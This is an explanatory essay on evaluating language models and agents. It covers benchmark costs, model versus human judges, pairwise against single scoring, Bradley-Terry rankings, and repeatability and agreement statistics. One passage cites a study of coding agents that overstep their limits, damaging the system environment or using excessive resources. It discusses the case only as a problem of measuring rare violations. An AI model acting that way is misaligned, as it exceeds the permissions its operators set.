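Testing agents, which are models that work through long tasks by running commands and using tools, shifts the cost from judging outputs to generating them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports spending about \$40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, a little under \$2 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of around \$800 for testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Harder tasks cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-engineering benchmark, cost more than \$2,200 for the most expensive of three models. These benchmarks measure ability, but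 a test of whether an agent stays within its authority would need similarly long runs.

Hugging Face estimates that PaperBench, where agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about \$8,000 to run and \$1,320 to grade with OpenAI's small o3-mini model as the judge. With the larger o1 as the judge, grading alone would cost about \$16,600, so the choice of judge can matter even when the runs are expensive.

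Published costs can also be unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that costs on an agent leaderboard differed from standardised estimates, based on token counts, by as much as 11.7 times. The benchmark it studied, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 coding tasks, and one evaluation can cost up to \$1,600, or \$32 a task. With 50 tasks and agents that succeed about half the time, even a paired comparison can't establish a gap of less than about 14 points. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power would take nearly 800 tasks, or about \$25,000 per agent at \$32 a task.

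Shortening a benchmark partly offsets the cost of adding models. Hugging Face describes a version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, that uses 100 questions instead of 14,000 and stays within about 2% of the full score. It also reports that computation could be cut by a factor of 100 to 200 on some ordinary test suites with nearly the same model ranking, but by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 on agent benchmarks. Very different models keep their ranking because the gaps between their scores are large, but two versions of one model may differ by less than the 2% error, which is too little for the shortened test to rank them reliably.

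### Cost per correct decision

A low price per judgment can be misleading when many judgments are wrong or unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost \$40.98 per 100 examples and local students cost \$68.75. The crowdworkers were also cheaper per 100 correct answers, at \$59.82 against \$85.13. But the researchers had to discard the work of many crowdworkers, which raised the cost to \$93.33 per 100 usable examples. Even if every usable answer had been correct, the crowdworkers would have cost more per correct answer than the students.

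Cost per correct judgment is a flawed measure, however, because a coin flip picks the better of two responses half the time for free. A team is paying for a decision, such as which of two versions to release. A fair comparison looks at how much each design costs to get that decision right with the same probability, when the gap between the versions is the smallest that matters to the team.

A less accurate judge needs a larger sample. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and equally likely to err in either direction, the measured gap shrinks to $2a - 1$ times the true one, and the sample has to grow by a factor of about $1/(2a-1)^2$. A judge with 90% accuracy needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as a perfect one, and a judge with 70% accuracy needs about six times as many.

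Yang, Chen and colleagues had lawyers judge the same legal tasks both by comparing two responses and by scoring single responses against a list of criteria. The comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, and the scores 54.2%. By the formula, scoring would need about 16 times as many judgments to reach the same decision. Each comparison also took less than half as long as scoring a response, so scoring would take more than 30 times as much of the lawyers' time overall. The intended order comes from prompts that told a model to write at three levels of quality, so these figures may not carry over to differences that arise naturally.

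Whether single scoring or pairwise comparison costs less can depend on the number of models. On a standard set of human preferences, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o picked the preferred response 88.0% of the time from single scores and 90.5% from direct comparisons in both orders. For two models, either method takes two calls per prompt, and comparison needs about 12% fewer prompts, so it costs less unless its longer inputs cancel the saving. For ten models, comparing all pairs takes 90 calls per prompt and single scoring takes ten, so comparison costs more even with 12% fewer prompts.

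By the same arithmetic, a model judge with only 56% accuracy would be better value than a flawless human at the hate-speech prices, where a human label costs nearly 80 times as much as a model's. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are random and extra responses cost almost nothing. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores and one version of the model writes longer answers, more judgments will make the team more confident in the wrong version. Combining the cheap judge with a small set of human labels can correct part of that error, and the cost of those labels belongs in $F$.

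## Scoring models one at a time or comparing them in pairs

The choice between single scoring and pairwise comparison depends on cost, the errors each method is prone to, and what each can show. Comparisons only rank models, while scores can in principle also show whether a model is good enough, although people and language models are often bad at giving them. Most researchers use comparisons. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large an evaluation with a model judge has to be, points out that three well-known rankings of chat models, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, all use pairs.

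### Turning verdicts into strengths

To get from a list of verdicts to a ranking, one usually assumes that each model has a hidden strength and that the stronger model wins more often, though not always. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a formula of this kind in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed another in 1952. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write both in one form:

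$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = F\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the strengths, $\sigma$ is the noise level in the verdicts, and $F$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Thurstone's curve is the cumulative normal distribution, which follows if the judge sees the gap in strength plus a normally distributed error and picks whichever model then looks stronger. The Bradley-Terry curve is the logistic function, $F(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

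If A is stronger than B by 1 and $\sigma$ is also 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, of winning the comparison, while Thurstone's model gives 84%. Strengths from the two models are therefore on different scales, though the rankings are usually similar. Many leaderboards convert Bradley-Terry strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a gap of 1 becomes about 174 points.

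Gaps in strength add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so A is stronger than C by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, and those strengths also predict the results for pairs that were never compared. But because the formula uses only differences in strength, adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no point on it means "acceptable".

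### Why people often compare better than they score

In theory, scoring should work better than comparing, because a score from 0 to 100 carries much more information than a choice between two items, and scores can be turned into choices by checking which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this argument with seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 people to either score items or compare pairs. The paper then converted each person's scores into comparisons between consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error.

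| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
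| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so the error rate for those tasks is the share of answers on which people disagreed. People did better on every task and took less time when comparing items in pairs, although part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, since one comparison covers two items.

The distances show most clearly why the argument for scoring fails. People's mileage estimates put the pairs in the right order barely more often than chance, yet the people who compared were right 83% of the time, so they evidently didn't compare by estimating two mileages and checking which was larger. The researchers compared each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers, so the results in this table can't be due to some people scoring more generously than others, which is the usual explanation.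 Those differences become an additional problem when an evaluator pools scores from several people.

Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because a comparison still carries at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurate the final estimates can be. With $n$ answers about $d$ items, the best method of estimation from scores has an average squared error per item of

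$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in one score. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error lies between two multiples of $d\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\sigma_o$ is the noise in one comparison. The numbers of items and answers enter both results in the same way, so the choice turns on how noisy each method is. Collecting more data improves both and doesn't change which is better.

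The theorem doesn't determine how much less noisy comparisons have to be. The two multiples depend on how far apart the items are, and they differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot that collects a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known.

The researchers also combined the answers of five people at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons ranked the items better than scores on all three. Kendall's tau was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.09 for scores on distances, 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes, and 0.28 and 0.13 on spelling mistakes. Scores did very slightly better at estimating the size of the differences between items for spelling, with a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358. To measure this error, the researchers had to rescale all the values to run from -1 to 1, because comparisons alone don't show where a scale begins or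 ends.

### Model judges and irrelevant features

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied the same choice with language models as judges and reached the opposite conclusion. It tested how the judges respond when one answer has an attractive feature that shouldn't count. The researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models, and first recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

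About 35% of verdicts flipped when the judges compared answers directly, and about 9% flipped when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges didn't consistently flip fewer verdicts. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA judge flipped more pairwise verdicts than the 3-billion one (38% against 33%), while the larger Qwen judge flipped fewer than the smaller one.

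A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, since a more confident answer may be more useful to the person who asked. A second experiment avoids this problem by using 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as the number of paragraphs, which a program can check. Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs in which both responses followed every instruction and told them to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Separate scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, but the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons.

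Some evaluators discourage ties in their instructions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt that allows a tie only if the responses are "truly indistinguishable". Tripathi and colleagues instead offered a tie as an ordinary third option. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two OpenAI judges that picked winners even though the average scores they gave the two sides differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

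A useless judge could do well on both of these tests. One that gave every response a 6 would never flip and would always tie, so it would beat all the real judges. Coarse scores may flip less simply because they distinguish less between responses, and the high tie rates make this more plausible. Tripathi and colleagues describe averaging the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. Such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the team presumably rounded them at some point, which would hide small effects of tone.

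Their variable-quality experiment tests the objection. For each prompt they made one response that followed all three formatting instructions and three worse ones that broke one, two or all of them. The two largest judges then had to identify the better response, which a judge that gave everything a 6 couldn't do. With no change of tone, both methods generally worked, especially when the worse response broke several instructions. When the researchers made only the worse response more assertive, the accuracy of direct comparison fell sharply, most of all for responses that broke one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scoring stayed about the same.

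So the objection fails, at least for faults of this size. A broken instruction is a clear fault that can easily lower a response's score by a point. Two competent answers to an open question may differ by much less, and would often get the same whole-number score. The experiment also covers only one of the three styles, and all its judges are open models from 2024, so the effect could be smaller with current models.

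The choice between scoring and comparing models affects leaderboards. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive without improving their content. These models climbed considerably in the ranking from direct comparisons, while the ranking from scores changed less.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It estimates the reliability of pairwise judging at no less than 0.82 and 0.93 in two cases, where 1 is perfect. Adding prompts could not raise the reliability of single scoring above a ceiling of between 0.60 and 0.80. Better instructions helped a good deal, and one change of template raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80. But pairwise judging was biased by the order in which the judge saw the responses, which shifted the result by 1.23 times the typical difference that the evaluation was meant to detect.

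These findings are probably compatible, because a judge that always picks the more assertive response is highly consistent, even though it is biased. Pairwise comparison removes much of the random error in scoring, but it can increase the systematic error when the judge is a model. The people in Shah and colleagues' experiments had little to distract them, because tone doesn't come into judging a circle.

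Irrelevant features can affect single scores too. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), seven judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. Most leaned towards the English answer, at least when the question was in English. The paper also cites earlier studies in which judges gave lower single scores to answers in languages with little training data. If two versions of a model tend to answer in different languages, switching from pairs to single scores won't remove this bias.

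### Verdicts that go in circles

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single strength score. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the verdicts are circular, or non-transitive, and no set of scores fits them. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular verdicts in AlpacaEval, which ranks models by their win rates against one fixed baseline. In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4 to 8% of prompts and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23%. Random verdicts would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 7.6 and 10.8% for two LLaMA 3 judges on another dataset.

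Sensitivity to the order of the responses causes some of the circles. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaged the results, it produced 17 to 44% fewer circles than when they assigned the order at random. Other circles remained even where order made no difference. For example, a judge may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its sensitivity to order but produced more circles. Allowing ties increased both, but without ties a judge has to pick a winner even when two responses are equally good.

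Separate scores can't form a circle on a single prompt, because numbers have an order. Win rates based on them can. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the study of such problems back to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who analysed majority voting. Suppose the scores on three prompts give these orders:

- Prompt 1: A, B, C
- Prompt 2: B, C, A
- Prompt 3: C, A, B

Model A beats model B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The win rate that Yang and colleagues use counts which model scored higher on each prompt, so it could rank the models in a cycle, which can't happen with average scores.

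### Baselines and tournaments

If a single number could capture each model's strength, the choice of baseline wouldn't affect the ranking, because a stronger model would have a higher win rate against any opponent. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and found no cycles among 20 models (where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), but the win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the ranked models, drew with GPT-4o at 50%. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but its win rate was 72%. GPT-4-Turbo is therefore four points ahead of GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but level with it when GPT-4o is the baseline.

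Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only four models had the same place in every ranking. This count exaggerates how much the rankings differed, because a single swap between neighbours moves two models, and sampling error alone would cause some swaps. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the models the same place.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They fit Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results together, so an unusual result against one opponent counts for less. To test the method they compared its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. They also tried both designs with an adjustment for length, which estimates what the verdicts would have been if the answers were equally long. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so Kendall's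 tau shows how many pairs come out in the opposite order from the human ranking:

| Design | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round-robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, adjusted for length | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round-robin, adjusted for length | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

Adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers corrects 17 or 18 pairs, while the tournament corrects four or five. The adjustment also takes no extra judgments, so a team with a limited budget should make it first.

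A full round-robin needs more contests with each model added, so Xu and colleagues also propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). Each result narrows down where the new model belongs in the ranking, and the next opponent comes from that part of it. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes about five contests instead of 20. In tests without the adjustment for length, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full tournament did. However, SWIM mostly pairs models of similar strength, where GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were most often circular, so its results may be less dependable for a group of very close models.

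When only some pairs of models are compared, the choice of pairs affects how accurately the models can be scored. Shah and colleagues consider two groups of items with many comparisons inside each group and only one pair linking them. Their upper limit on the total squared error grows with the cube of the number of items, compared with the square when the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. Two laboratories would have this problem if each compared its own models thoroughly but only one comparison linked the two sets.

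It is also unclear whether the Bradley-Terry model should take wins or the probabilities a judge gives to each side as input. Xu and colleagues got better estimates from probabilities, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) often found the reverse with smaller open judges. When DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model judged summaries, the rankings based on wins had an average correlation of 0.36 with human rankings, compared with 0.33 for those based on probabilities. If the probabilities fitted the Bradley-Terry model, both inputs would give the same ranking.

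Some tournaments don't estimate strengths. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidate translations in both orders and gives each one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a tie. Dividing this total by the number of contests gives the net win margin, which researchers also use to measure safety.

### Why a win margin can't show that a model is safe

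Imagine an ideal safety judge. If one response is safe and the other unsafe, it picks the safe one, and otherwise it declares a tie. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the shares of prompts on which models A and B respond unsafely. A wins when only B is unsafe and loses when only A is, so its net win margin is

$$m = P(\text{only } B \text{ unsafe}) - P(\text{only } A \text{ unsafe})$$

Adding the probability that both are unsafe to each term leaves the difference unchanged. The first term becomes the probability that B is unsafe and the second the probability that A is, which gives

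$$m = u_B - u_A$$

The margin is the difference between the two models' unsafe rates, whether or not they fail on the same prompts. It is 0.20 if B is unsafe on 40% of prompts and A on 20%, and also if B is unsafe on 21% and A on 1%. A company that requires an unsafe rate below 5% should reject A in the first case but could accept it in the second, so it can't decide from the margin alone.

Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 60% in both cases. If ties are left out and the models fail independently, A wins 73% of the remaining comparisons in the first case and 96% in the second. But a model that is unsafe on 0.1% of prompts would also win 96% against one that is unsafe on 2.6%, so this figure doesn't reveal the unsafe rate either.

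Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, study how to restore a model's safety after further training has weakened it. Their safety score is a net win margin, with GPT-3.5-Turbo comparing each model's responses with those of the original base model. They chose pairwise comparison because they expected absolute scores to be unstable. On CATQA, a set of harmful questions, the safety-trained version of one model scores 76% and that of a second, smaller model scores 34%. These scores don't establish which model is safer, because each is relative to a different base model, and the second base model may have been safer to begin with. Even with an ideal judge, a score of 76% means only that the model is unsafe on at most 24% of the questions, and 34% that it is unsafe on at most 66%, so both models could be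 safe on every question.

Their judge isn't ideal in this sense because it is told to say which response is more harmful and to avoid ties where possible, so it can pick a winner between two refusals. Suppose models A and B are each unsafe on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, and the judge prefers A's style of refusal 60% of the time. Both responses are safe on about 90% of prompts, so A gets a margin of about 0.18 without being any safer. This is almost as large as the margin in the two examples above.

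You can calculate A's unsafe rate from the margin if you know B's, since $u_A = u_B - m$. But to find B's rate, someone has to label B's responses safe or unsafe one at a time, and they could label A's the same way.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) describes another way to score a single model using pairs. The evaluator takes existing pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and counts how often the model gives the preferred one a higher score, such as a higher probability. By Li's formula, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The method doesn't require a second model for comparison, but Li stresses that the result is always relative to the chosen pairs. It also tests the model on existing responses rather than on ones it writes itself. A model may rank a refusal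 above dangerous instructions and still write such instructions when a user asks.

### Choosing by purpose

Pairwise comparison is usually better for ranking models of similar quality, because coarse scores hide small differences. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and the analysis should adjust for length. A round-robin is practical for a handful of models, but a longer list needs a method like SWIM. If the models differ noticeably in tone or language, the team should also score the responses separately against explicit criteria. When the two methods disagree about the winner, a person should read some of the responses on which they differ. A pilot with human labels, as Shah and colleagues suggest, can show which method is more accurate for the responses being evaluated.

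Single scores are more convenient for tracking one model over time, provided the judge, its instructions and the prompts stay the same. If each version is compared only with the one before, the errors accumulate, so after ten steps with independent errors the uncertainty in the total change is about three times that of one step. Circular verdicts can also make every version appear to beat its predecessor even when the latest is no better than the first. A team that prefers pairs should keep the responses of an early version and compare each new version with those too.

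A release threshold requires scoring models one at a time, preferably by marking each response pass or fail under a written standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematical reasoning, notes that separate scoring matters most where an application needs calibrated absolute judgments. Pass/fail labels show how often a model is unsafe, which an average score of 6.1 out of 7 does not, but they are reliable only if the judge's error rate is small compared with the threshold. A judge that catches every unsafe response and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones makes a true unsafe rate of 1% look like about 3%. The sample also has to be large enough, since a model with no unsafe responses on 300 independent prompts could still have a true unsafe rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

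A team that has to choose a model version and decide whether to release it can use the same responses for both decisions. The team can compare the versions in pairs, then label the winner's responses one at a time, and move on to the runner-up if the winner fails.

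## Checking that a metric agrees with itself, with people and with other metrics

Calling a metric "consistent" can mean that it gives the same result when repeated, agrees with human judgment, or agrees with other metrics. A metric can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs a separate check. An evaluator can check repeatability by running the metric again, agreement with people by comparing its results with human labels, and agreement with other metrics by comparing their scores on the same group of models.

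### Repeating the same measurement

For a judge that compares two responses, the simplest measure of repeatability is the flip rate. The evaluator asks for a verdict on the same pair $N$ times and finds the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ are the numbers of verdicts for A, for B and for a tie. If 50 runs give 30 verdicts for A, 15 for B and 5 ties, the flip rate is 0.40. The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate, because either run can differ from the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of $f$, that chance is $2f(1-f)$, so a flip rate of 0.2 means two runs disagree 32% of the time.

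In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks, from coding to ethics. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. This flip rate averaged 2.9% on the 14 most stable tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up in only 22 of the 50 runs, a flip rate of 56%. A rate above 50% was possible only because the judge could declare a tie.

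A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. On the 15 less stable tasks, 15 runs were enough for 90%, but even 50 were too few for 95%, because extra runs help least when a judge's verdicts are nearly evenly split. If a judge favours response A 80% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will favour A 99% of the time, but if it favours A only 60% of the time, the figure is 75%.

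Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark would have 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart. That probably overstates the problem, because many flips cancel out. At the flip rates above, random flips would typically move a win rate by only about 3 points per run, compared with about 5 points of sampling error from using only 100 questions.

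The 13.6% may not hold for other judges. The two judges tested are small models from one provider, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality as a stress test. The judges gave the two sets of responses average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. He also randomized the order of the responses between runs, so some flips may come from a preference for one position. The flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output.

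*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 17 judges from several providers and found them steadier. GPT-4o-mini's individual runs matched its majority verdict 97.5% of the time on MT-Bench and 93.9% on JudgeBench, another set of comparisons. However, swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench items and 38.0% of JudgeBench items. The paper calls the share of verdicts that change with order the "flip rate", but flip rates in other papers may not measure the same thing. A judge can also be very consistent across runs and still be sensitive to order. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B's runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 18.9% of items.

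Identical reruns don't show this sensitivity to order or how much the verdict depends on the instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the majority verdict on a borderline task can change even when the instructions stay the same.

### Repeatability of scores

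Evaluators who use scores instead of verdicts often report an intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The version in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is ICC(2,1):

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The first variance reflects differences between items, the second reflects differences in how high each run's scores are overall, and the third reflects the remaining noise. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores the second kind of difference, so *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking model judges with fewer human labels, describes it as measuring correlation but not agreement. If a judge scores three responses 4, 6 and 8 on one run and 5, 7 and 9 on the next, the Pearson correlation is a perfect 1 but the ICC is 0.89.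 If a response needs a score of 7 to pass, the second response fails on the first run and passes on the next.

The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Random noise in a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so an 8 and a 9 could easily reflect the same quality. If the errors are independent, averaging three scores would raise GPT-4o-mini's ICC to about 0.80.

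ICC depends on the items as well as the judge. Nearly all the responses in Yagubyan's study were very good, so their quality varied little. If it had varied with a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have given an ICC of about 0.92. A high ICC measured on a mixture of good and terrible responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge can reliably compare two good ones.

The model under test can also behave differently from run to run. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and task difficulty. ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per task for structured tasks, but needed at least 32 attempts for complex reasoning.

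Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that when a team replaces part of an agent system, it should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This seems too strict. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an ICC of 1. An agent that always solves 95% of the tasks and solves the others half the time has an ICC just under 0.5, although it is obviously better.

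PrefHit should easily pass a repeatability test, because neither beam search nor the comparison of embeddings uses random sampling. The gold order is less likely to be repeatable, because two labellers with the same instructions could easily rank the same five answers differently. Having a second labeller rank the answers to some of the questions would be a more useful test than running the calculation twice.

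### Agreement with people

The simplest measure of agreement with people is the percentage of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. Across 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed, model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 responses:

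| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 1 | 5 |
| Person: safe | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 responses, which sounds good. But a judge that called every response safe would agree with the person on 94. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that would arise by chance if each gave out the same number of labels at random:

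$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Both call 6% of the responses unsafe, so $P_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 = 0.887$, and kappa is only 0.11. If each had called half the responses unsafe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Some researchers regard the low value as a defect of kappa, which they call the "kappa paradox". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, leaves kappa out of its main results because one label dominates its validation sets. It reports raw agreement and two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which are much less sensitive to rare labels. For the table above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, even though the judge caught only one of the six unsafe responses. Kappa's low value is therefore a more useful warning for a safety metric.

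Kappa can be near zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 rewritten moral dilemmas met the researchers' requirements. They agreed on 94%, but kappa was -0.02. One rater failed one item and the other failed five, and since they disagreed on six items, they never failed the same one. All their agreement therefore came from items that both passed, so it is not evidence that either rater could recognise a bad one.

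The same problem arises with rare safety violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, kappa with human labels was 0.85 for violations that involve reading files, but -0.01 for damage to the system environment and -0.02 for excessive use of resources. The paper attributes the low values largely to how rarely these violations occurred. That is reasonable, but it is still unclear whether the judge can detect them. To find out, an evaluator would need to collect more examples and report what share of the violations the judge catches and what share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags.

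Averages can hide weak spots of this kind. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus. On individual criteria, such as whether the response validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team should check agreement on the criterion that matters most for its decision, because a judge with a good average can still miss the most dangerous failures.

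People also disagree with each other, so a kappa of 1 is often an unrealistic target. When human annotators sorted moral verdicts into categories for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, their kappa with each other was 0.59, and the kappa between people and GPT-4.1-mini was 0.41. The model fell short of human agreement by 0.18, a much smaller gap than the one between its kappa and 1.

For a ranking of models, the relevant measure is a rank correlation. Kendall's tau counts pairs in the wrong order, as described earlier. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each model and, when there are no ties, equals

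$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from -1 to 1.

### Which errors change a ranking

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to explain why a judge that often disagrees with people on single pairs can still rank the items well. If A is only 0.1 stronger than B, it should win about 52% of comparisons, so a verdict for B is unsurprising and has little effect on the estimated ranking. If the gap is 3, A should win 95%, so a verdict for B is strong evidence of an error, but percent agreement counts both verdicts equally.

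The argument was first tested in a simulation where every judge agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs, but the judges erred on different pairs. Judges that erred mostly on far pairs, where one item was much better, recovered the correct ranking much less well than judges whose errors were spread evenly. An agreement rate therefore can't show how good a ranking will be.

The experiment with real judges used six small models, two each from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The models compared 200 school texts by how easy students would find them, and 200 student essays by quality. Human ratings provided the correct ranking. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Brocai and Becker measured how often it gave the same verdict both times. In every case the judge was less consistent on close pairs than on far ones.

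With six judges and two collections of texts, there were 12 points for comparing consistency with the accuracy of the final ranking:

| Pairs on which consistency was measured | Spearman correlation with ranking accuracy | p-value, corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| Closest quarter | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Furthest quarter | 0.90 | 0.001 |

Overall consistency can be misleading. On the school texts, the smaller Google model, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict after the two texts were swapped on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings were almost equally accurate, correlating with the human order at 0.68 and 0.69. Almost all of Gemma's inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever text came first, so showing each pair in both orders turned them into ties.

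The overall pattern also holds without Gemma-3-4B, which is enough of an outlier that it could have produced the pattern. Recalculated from the printed figures without that model, the correlation is still 0.85 for far pairs but drops to 0.24 for all pairs.

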